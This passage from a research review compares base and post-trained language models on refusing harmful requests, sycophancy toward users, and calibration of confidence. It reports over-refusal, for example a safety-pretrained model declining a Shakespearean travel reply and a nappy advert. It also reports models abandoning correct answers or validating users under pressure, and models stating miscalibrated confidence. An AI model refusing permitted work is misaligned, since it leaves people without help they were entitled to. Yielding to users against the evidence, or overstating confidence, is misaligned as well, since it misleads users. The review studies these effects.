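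Filtering removes text in which someone complies with a harmful request, but unlike adding examples of refusals, it doesn't show the model what to write instead, so the model might just write something irrelevant. Qwen3.5's 97.5% is hard to explain through human manners or filtering alone. Added refusals, or data written by a model that refuses, seem more likely explanations, though Peng and colleagues' test can't confirm this.

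Finally, the prompt may lead the model to play a role in which refusing is normal. One commenter wrote that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples than an "assistant". Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% is the best evidence for this explanation, since the weights stayed the same. The explanation is compatible with the others, because the model must have learned that assistants decline things from some text, which could be about secretaries, customer service, fictional robots or chatbots.

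### How to tell the explanations apart

Models trained only on old text could show whether refusal before post-training depends on chatbot text or modern data filters. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931, and a twin with the same architecture trained on the modern web. The talkie announcement gives no refusal rates, but anyone with the base models of talkie and its twin could measure them by sending each the same harmful and harmless requests.

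If the 1930 model refused selectively when the prompt cast it as an assistant or a secretary, human writing would be enough to produce the behaviour. If only the twin refused, the cause would remain unclear, because the web differs from old books and newspapers in much more than its chatbot text. Some post-1930 text also leaked into talkie's training data, since the model could answer a question about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The test would have to use the base model, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge responses during post-training, and talkie may have learned some of Claude's habits.

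A cleaner experiment would train one model on a full web corpus, a second on that corpus without chatbot transcripts, and a third on that corpus without harmful material. Each model would then answer the same requests as an assistant, a henchman and an anonymous forum user. Comparing the models would isolate the effect of the training data, and comparing the roles within one model would isolate the effect of the prompt.

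### Refusing at all and refusing the right requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test made up only of harmful requests. Developers also want a model to answer other requests, so it has to learn when to refuse as well as how. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples of harmless requests refused by SafeLM, a model whose pretraining included safety material. SafeLM refused to use a Shakespearean style in a response about a trip to Japan, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. It also refused to design a nappy advertisement, on the grounds that it wouldn't help with anything about children's products.

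Base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. In Kissane and colleagues' test, base models refused only 3% of harmless requests, and their odds of refusing were about 30 times higher for harmful ones. The chat models also refused 3% of harmless requests, but their odds of refusing were about 290 times higher for harmful ones. On this test, post-training made the models refuse far more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

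But everyday harmless requests are easy to tell from harmful ones, so a model could do well by reacting to words like "bomb" or "kill". Such a model would wrongly refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that a single word could make small open models decline a harmless request. Replacing the word that most strongly triggered refusal also made them somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. So even 48% against 3% doesn't show that a model has learned the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

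Better tests use matched requests that differ in how harmful they are. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. Within each set, the framing of the task stays the same and only the level of risk changes. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) takes harmful requests, removes the words that made them harmful, and fills the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms in up to 60 languages. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests in one test set, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the matching harmless requests and Qwen refused 3.5%. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown this difference. The true rates of mistaken refusal may be lower, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that the requests meant to be harmless were harmless.

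Training affects a model's ability to refuse differently from its ability to tell which requests to refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus 8B, an open instruct model, on their safety data and tested it with requests wrapped in jailbreaks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced harmful answers from 31.8% to 0.9% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.3% to 20.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then reduced harmful answers to 0.2% and refusals of harmless requests to 8.5%. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in Hausa, where SFT made refusals more fluent and DPO reduced mistaken refusals to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful request.

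Part of the problem is that examples of refusal may teach a model to refuse in response to the wrong cue. Neuwinger and colleagues added short harmless requests to their training data because otherwise nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals. A model trained on that data could have learned to refuse any short request.

### Where refusal fits the prior and where it conflicts

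Refusal probably conflicts, in the loosest sense, with what models learn in pretraining, although none of these studies counted how often requests in ordinary text are refused.

When a model writes as an assistant, whether refusal conflicts with its prior depends on the model. Refusal fits the prior of Qwen3.5-9B, is about as likely as not for Llama 3, and conflicts mildly with the prior of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and more strongly with that of OLMo 2 1B. For most of these models, refusal is much closer to the 30% row of the earlier theoretical example than to the 0.1% row, so it should be fairly easy to train.

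As with saying "I don't know", the hard part of refusing is learning when to do it. Base models can separate obviously harmful requests from everyday ones, so pretraining provides a rough boundary between what to refuse and what to answer. It can't provide the exact boundary, because developers choose it and two developers may disagree about the same virology question. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't indicate which of them will train the model.

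## Disagreeing with users, before and after post-training

Post-training makes most models refuse harmful requests more often, but it often makes them less likely to disagree with users. Base models already give some weight to whatever a user claims. Post-training usually adds reassurance, agreement with the user's opinions and a tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects. These are all forms of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. These forms can arise at different stages of training, and studies that measured different forms have reached opposite conclusions about where sycophancy comes from.

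### The early conflict

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models when rerunning one of Perez's tests. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

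Sharma and colleagues (2023) instead pointed to human preferences as a source of sycophancy. In Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. People and preference models sometimes picked a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Human preferences became the usual explanation, although researchers rarely tested it by examining models from earlier training stages.

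### Three tests at every stage

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers published a checkpoint from each training stage. Tülu 3's base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

SycEval tests models with questions about mathematics and medicine, followed by rebuttals that argue for a wrong answer. Its score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the Perez test, users describe themselves and their opinions on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, then ask the model to take a side. A score of 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, mostly in personal advice, by how often a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation. On all three tests, higher scores mean more sycophancy.

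| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (rebuttals) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
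| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

From base to final model, all three families yielded less to rebuttals but showed more opinion-matching and social sycophancy. Most of this increase had occurred by the end of SFT. Preference training raised only four of the nine scores, by 4.2 points on average. The exceptions were SmolLM3's opinion-matching, which had already reached 96.1% in midtraining, and OLMo 3's, which rose most during RLVR, after preference training.

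The fall in yielding comes mainly from maths questions. Between the base and final models, the rate on these questions dropped from 66% to 25% in SmolLM3, from 77% to 61% in OLMo 3 and from 55% to 25% in Tülu 3. On medical questions it rose from 66% to 80% in SmolLM3 and from 61% to 72% in Tülu 3, and barely changed in OLMo 3. SFT raised the medical rate in all three families, and preference training then lowered it. Post-training may help more with maths because a model can check a user's answer by redoing the calculation, but can't check a claim about a disease this way.

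The social score also combines behaviours that post-training affects differently. Yang and colleagues counted only coherent responses to open-ended requests for advice, and found that base models validated the user's feelings 37–47% of the time and final models 60–88%, compared with 19% for people answering the same requests. But base models already accepted the user's framing in more than 90% of responses, compared with 63% for people, and post-training made little consistent difference. The figures for base models are less reliable than the others because only a third to a half of their responses were coherent enough to count.

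Another part of ELEPHANT shows that a base model's score can be misleading. It uses posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users decided that they had. SmolLM3's base model sided with the poster 0.2% of the time and OLMo 3's did so 99.7% of the time. Each model gave the same verdict on almost every post, so these rates don't show how frank or sycophantic it was.

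### Gap, push and flip

A model can keep its answer when a user suggests another because it gives the user's claim little weight, or because it was already very confident. Yao and colleagues separate these two explanations by giving a model a multiple-choice question, once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and comparing the probabilities it assigns to each option.

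The gap is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer. Suppose the correct answer is C and the user suggests B:

| | Before the suggestion | After it | Gap before | Gap after | Push | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
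| Unsure model | C 50%, B 25% | C 33%, B 50% | 0.69 | −0.41 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Sure model | C 96%, B 2% | C 92%, B 6% | 3.87 | 2.77 | 1.10 | No |

In both rows, the user's suggestion triples the odds of B against C. A test that counted only changed answers would score the second model as more resistant, even though the suggestion shifted both models' odds by the same factor.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from five model families. After post-training, a typical model's first choice led its second by two to twenty times as much as before, while accuracy on three of the four question sets rose only slightly or not at all. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base versions when the claim came before the question, although the claim pushed them no less. The larger leads also make models less likely to change a wrong answer when the user is right.

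Every base model moved towards the suggested option, and how far it moved depended on who made the claim. A professor had more influence than a stranger who was nearly always wrong, and an insistent user had more than a hesitant one. Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and checked them in each base model and its released descendant on every question set. The direction of the difference matched in 196 of 200 cases.

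Part of this effect is priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't claim that B is correct, yet it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. In base models, a claim by the professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds beyond a mere mention, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. This isn't clearly a fault, because when a text says that a professor answered B, the answer often is B, and a good predictor should use that evidence. It becomes sycophancy when the claim outweighs the model's own knowledge.

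Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* and got a very different result. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, badly solved examples or an invented earlier reply by the assistant. Four of the five base models flipped only 0.2–4% as many answers as their instruct versions. Llama 3.1 8B's base model flipped 11 answers, while its instruct version flipped about 5,950.

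The difference between push and flips can't fully explain this, because Yao and colleagues found more flips in base models than in released ones when the claim came before the question. One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues compared counts, and a base model that got fewer of the original questions right had fewer chances to flip. Gupta and colleagues also used a much broader mix of cues.

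The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose base model flipped 50% more answers than its instruct version. Gupta and colleagues suggest that pretraining data filtered or generated by earlier Qwen models may have contributed, though they couldn't test this.

### Objecting after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer first, then had the user reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason to change the answer and suggests no alternative. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by the size of the gap, a measure of the model's confidence. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 dropped no more than 20% of their correct answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the most confident fifth. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers in the least confident fifth, and between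 6% and 52% in the most confident.

This weakness was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, so the recipe seems to matter more than the type of training.

Naming a wrong answer was more effective. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models adopted the wrong answer on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. Placing the same sentence before the question changed only 12–52% of answers. Most of these models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give up its weakest answers first. Qwen2.5's instruct version did give up its weakest answers first. It adopted the user's answer on only about a quarter of the questions it had answered most firmly, fewer than its base model did.

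### Why the base models' scores differ so much

The 59–78% rate at which Yang and colleagues' base models gave in is hard to reconcile with base models that nearly always stand by their answers. Much of the difference probably comes from Yang and colleagues' rebuttals, which always name a wrong answer and usually add a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation. Half of the rebuttals come before the model has answered, so they test deference to a claim in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues also found in every base model. When Yao and colleagues' user named a wrong answer in the second turn, Llama 3.1's base model adopted it about half the time, not far from its 59% score on SycEval.

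Yang and colleagues' method of testing base models may also raise their scores. The models wrote free-form answers for another model to judge, and the researchers removed incoherent outputs in which a model had begun inventing its own questions, so the score covers only the remaining responses. When a rebuttal followed an answer, the prompt for base models ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer has changed. The prompt for post-trained models had no such label. The study also lacked a neutral follow-up to show how many answers would have changed without pressure.

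Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, included that control in a study of 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Their main test uses short moral stories, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They write the assistant's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then states the opposite opinion, makes a bare challenge or says something neutral. Capitulation is the increase in the probability that the model changes the verdict, relative to its probability after the neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict after a neutral remark with an average probability of 46%, so a test without this control could badly overstate sycophancy.

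In most lineages, the model already capitulated to users before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. Capitulation to bare challenges rose about 2,000 steps later. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, capitulated little until supervised fine-tuning, while K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first published checkpoint. Post-training then increased capitulation in some lineages and reduced it in others, by a median of 11 points.

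OLMo 3 is therefore evidence against the idea that post-training alone makes models drop an answer after a bare objection. Its midtraining data may explain this result, since the base model had already been trained on many assistant responses. The planted verdicts may also matter, because a model might drop a planted verdict more easily than an answer it generated. But Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3–4 billion parameters dropped their answers after a bare objection about half the time. So not all base models are as firm as the three in Yao and colleagues' test.

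Average rates also don't show which questions a model yields on. For each released model, Huang and Cai tried to predict those questions from other checkpoints, after accounting for how those checkpoints behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a model that another developer had post-trained from the same base removed only 19%, and base models generally helped little. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's instruct model, though both started from Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training largely determines which questions a model yields on, though the prior may influence how much it yields.

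### When preference training amplifies sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from the same tilting formula as before and derive an exact condition under which preference training increases agreement with a false belief.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the model agrees before preference training. Let A be the average of exp(β × reward) over its agreeing responses, and C the same average over all its other responses. After training, the probability of agreement is

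p × A / Z, where Z = p × A + (1 − p) × C

Subtracting p gives the change:

p(1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

The odds of agreement are therefore multiplied by A/C, so agreement increases exactly when A is larger than C. This is the Price equation again, with agreement as the trait.

With a small β, the condition is roughly that agreeing responses get a higher average reward than corrections. With a larger β, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing responses gets 3 and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.3. At β = 0.5, A is 1.35 and C is 1.65, so training reduces agreement. At β = 1, A is 2.91 and C is 2.72, so training increases it.

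Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the people who compare responses. Developers often fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that judges prefer one response to the other. If that model fits the judges' choices, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correction are positive. Agreement can therefore earn a lower average reward even if judges prefer it in most comparisons. For example, if an agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning each of nine comparisons but a 1% chance of winning the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

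Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. For each of many factual questions, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

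### Does the condition fit the stages?

If rewards favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, preference training should have mixed effects. Yang and colleagues did find mixed effects, with four scores rising, four falling and one unchanged. However, they didn't measure the reward gap on their test prompts, so their results fit the condition but don't really test it.

The condition also doesn't cover SFT, which uses no reward. Preference training usually starts from the SFT checkpoint, so p already includes any sycophancy that SFT added. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop preference training from increasing it. This penalty would have left most of the opinion-matching and social sycophancy in the models that Yang and colleagues studied.

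Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often models abandoned correct answers to multiple-choice questions after eleven different challenges. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed about the same through RLVR. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO lowered the rate slightly.

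For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models, using different pairs of teacher models to write the responses. The logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

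As Shapira and colleagues' condition would lead us to expect, sycophancy rises when training favours the more sycophantic source and falls when it favours the other. But the pairs contain almost no examples of the behaviour itself. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of which showed a model giving in to a false claim. The model must have generalised from subtler differences between the teachers' responses, and a formula that treats each prompt separately can't explain this generalisation.

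On the same OLMo 3 checkpoints, Yang and colleagues found that DPO raised yielding by only 3.3 points. The higher starting rate in their test doesn't explain the difference from Blank and colleagues' result, because DPO multiplied the odds of yielding by 1.15 in their test and by about 3.5 in Blank and colleagues'. The wording of the challenges may explain it. One of Blank and colleagues' challenges, "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", demands an apology without offering an answer, whereas SycEval's challenges always offer one.

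### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to locate sycophancy in the training data. In each final model, they found a direction in the internal activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then scored training examples by how strongly they activated it. On average, SFT and preference data scored equally for SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher for OLMo 3. But SFT used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every model family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

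The examples make this less convincing. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school maths problems, and a typical response calculates whether a farmer's cows have gained weight. SmolLM3's consists of summaries, including one that says someone named Michael is pleased with a project's progress. Neither response flatters a user or agrees with a mistake, so the scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone or the presence of named people.

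The average score of preference data also poorly predicts what DPO teaches, because DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses. Blank and colleagues found that SFT on the preferred responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. In Yang and colleagues' data, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so preference training selected for the direction, even though the models' sycophancy scores often fell.

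Human preferences could still be responsible for a rise in sycophancy during SFT. Existing assistants that had already been through preference training generated a sizeable share of the SFT data. A new model could learn their sycophancy by imitation before its own preference training begins.

### Which kinds of disagreement conflict with the prior

Disagreeing with a factual claim in the prompt conflicts with what a model learned in pretraining only when the model is unsure of its answer. Base models tend to agree with the claim, but this tendency is usually too weak to change an answer they are confident in. Post-training helps mostly by making models more confident in their answers, but in several model families it also increases the influence of the user's claim.

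The base models of Llama 3.1, Mistral and, for most questions, Qwen2.5 tend to stand by an answer when a user objects without giving a reason. The simple hypothesis implies that this behaviour should be easy to keep, but post-training weakened it in all three, so pretraining isn't why these models give way. OLMo 3's base model already gives way to such objections, at least when researchers supply its first verdict, but it started doing so only after instruction data was added to its training.

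Base models differ more from each other when the user replies with a specific wrong answer. Llama 3.1's base model is about as likely to switch answers as to keep its original one, regardless of its initial confidence, while Mistral's keeps the answers in which it had the highest confidence. Post-training made both models much more likely to switch.

In all three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, disagreeing with a user's opinion conflicts mildly with what the models learn in pretraining. The base models' odds of siding with the user are about 2.5 to 1, and the final models' odds are between 11 and 14 to 1. Most of the final models' bias toward the user's opinion therefore comes from midtraining and post-training.

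In personal advice, challenging the user's framing conflicts strongly with what language models learn in pretraining, and post-training doesn't reliably change that. Withholding validation doesn't conflict with pretraining, since base models leave it out of more than half of their coherent responses. Developers who want models to validate users less mainly have to avoid teaching them to do so in post-training.

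## Calibrated confidence, before and after post-training

When a base model answers a short factual question, the probability it gives its answer is usually close to how often such answers are right. Post-training often breaks this match. Users see the confidence a model puts into words, not these probabilities, and that stated confidence is already poorly calibrated in base models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three kinds of confidence in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Token confidence is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the response, such as "I am 70% sure". Behavioural confidence shows in hedging or in declining to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one kind and badly in another.

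### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 50% | 0.10 |
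| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 96% | 76% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so zero is perfect. Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The result depends on where researchers draw the bins, so small differences between papers mean little.

A low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in the table got 66 answers right, so if it had given every answer 66% confidence, its error would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to pick out the wrong ones. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

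### Why predicting text gives calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives 70% probability to one answer and 30% to the only alternative, but the first is right just 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3), or 0.696 nats. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, and no other value would give a lower loss.

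*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it can't reduce its loss by adjustments of this kind. They assume that pretraining makes the easy improvements. To make the adjustment, a model needs, before it writes the first word, some estimate of which answer it will give. They therefore predict that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but might not be when they reason step by step, because the final answer is then hard to foresee.

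To test this, they sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When they reasoned step by step, base models were underconfident in maths. On GSM8K, for example, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

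Log loss doesn't teach a model when to say "I am 70% sure" or "I don't know", because the people who wrote its training text were describing their own knowledge, not the model's. A base model could give an answer a well-calibrated probability of 70% and then continue with "I'm 95% sure", because confident people write that.

### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options by letter. The paper also measured P(True), the probability that a model shown a proposed answer would call it true. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them.

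Their RLHF models seemed miscalibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. That setting divides all log-odds by 2.5, so a 99% preference between two options becomes 86%. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the models' preferences without scrambling them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reported that post-training harmed calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine later model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any.

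The most direct recent comparison comes from Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They also ran the instruction-tuned models without the chat template, to separate its effect from that of the training. These are the average calibration errors across the six models:

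| How confidence was measured | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each option's letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase, "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Post-training roughly tripled the error in the letter probabilities, even as it raised accuracy from 68% to 73%. The template added only a little to the error. The increase varied a lot between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B.

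Stated confidence was poorly calibrated in the base models and worse in the instruction-tuned ones. However, the test exaggerates how misleading stated confidence would be in normal use. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, so three-quarters of those answers were wrong. A model that rated every option at 85% would have a calibration error of 0.60, close to what the instruction-tuned models scored. A user would normally ask only about the answer the model chose, which is right much more often.

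*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities. Token probabilities also depend on the question's wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that pooling a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question measured its uncertainty better than repeatedly asking one version.

### More confidence in its own answers

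Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models were overconfident partly because they were judging answers presented as their own. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. The gaps for GPT-5.2 were 8, 11 and 22 points.

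Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the assistant's answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. When they appeared in the user's message, it ranged from about 135% to 243%. Moving an answer into the user's message before asking about it is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though it doesn't remove it.

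Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this bias with sycophancy, which should have made models more confident in the user's answer. But the user's message only listed an answer below the question, with no claim that the user believed it, so the models had no opinion to agree with. The same model can have both biases. It may rate its own answer too highly when asked neutrally and still drop it when the user objects.

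### How post-training sharpens probabilities

If a model's top answer is right on 60% of a large set of questions with two plausible answers each, and the model can't distinguish the exceptions, log loss is lowest when it gives the top answer a probability of 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers favours a different probability. A model that gives its top answer 60% of the time is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of its attempts, while a model that always gives its top answer is right on 60%. Without a KL penalty, training therefore pushes the top answer's probability towards 100%, and the calibration error rises from zero towards 0.40.

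Preference training has a similar effect. If judges always prefer the right answer, the favourite wins 60% of comparisons, and its reward advantage under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the tilting formula, training adds β times this advantage to the favourite's log-odds, which were already 0.41. Even with β at 1, the favourite's probability rises to 69%. With β at 20, it reaches 99.98%.

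That last value is equivalent to the DPO setting that Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used in *Know When You're Wrong*. They argue more generally that SFT fits the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO favour the better response even when it is only slightly better.

SFT can also sharpen probabilities, although it uses log loss. Each prompt in SFT usually comes with one fixed response, and repeated training on it pushes its probability towards 100%, even if other answers were plausible. The model may then be just as certain about questions it hasn't seen. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning also has this effect because it makes a model's internal representations of different prompts less varied. In that paper, label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the given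 token to the others, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy.

Preference training seems to harm calibration more than SFT does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the version trained with DPO after SFT was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one base model, but the result is what the difference in training objectives would lead us to expect.

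None of this provides a useful training signal for stated confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model's confidence in it was very high or very low. Human feedback may even reward overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often scored confident responses higher, whether or not they were correct.

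Training can also change when a reasoning model's confidence is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further training in maths and measured confidence by how peaked their token probabilities were (*Post-Training Shifts Confidence*). Before any reasoning, the original model's confidence predicted which problems it would solve slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC fell to 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. But its confidence over a finished solution had become useful. Letting only the most confident tenth of its solutions vote on the answer raised accuracy from 57% to 63%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the copy trained with supervised fine-tuning from 60% to 54%.

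### Training for sycophancy

If rewards for pleasing people cause overconfidence, training a model to be sycophantic should worsen its calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's calibration error was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 afterwards. A copy given ordinary supervised fine-tuning on trivia had an error of 0.099. The sycophantic model's error did not differ from either baseline by a statistically significant amount.

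This is weak evidence that sycophancy leaves calibration intact. The training lasted only 750 steps, and Sahoo reports that the model resisted it. The starting model seems to have been post-trained, since it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before the experiment began. Any earlier damage to calibration would already be included in the 0.097. The test questions contained no user opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how confident the model would be in an answer that it gave to agree with a user.

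### Restoring calibration with SFT

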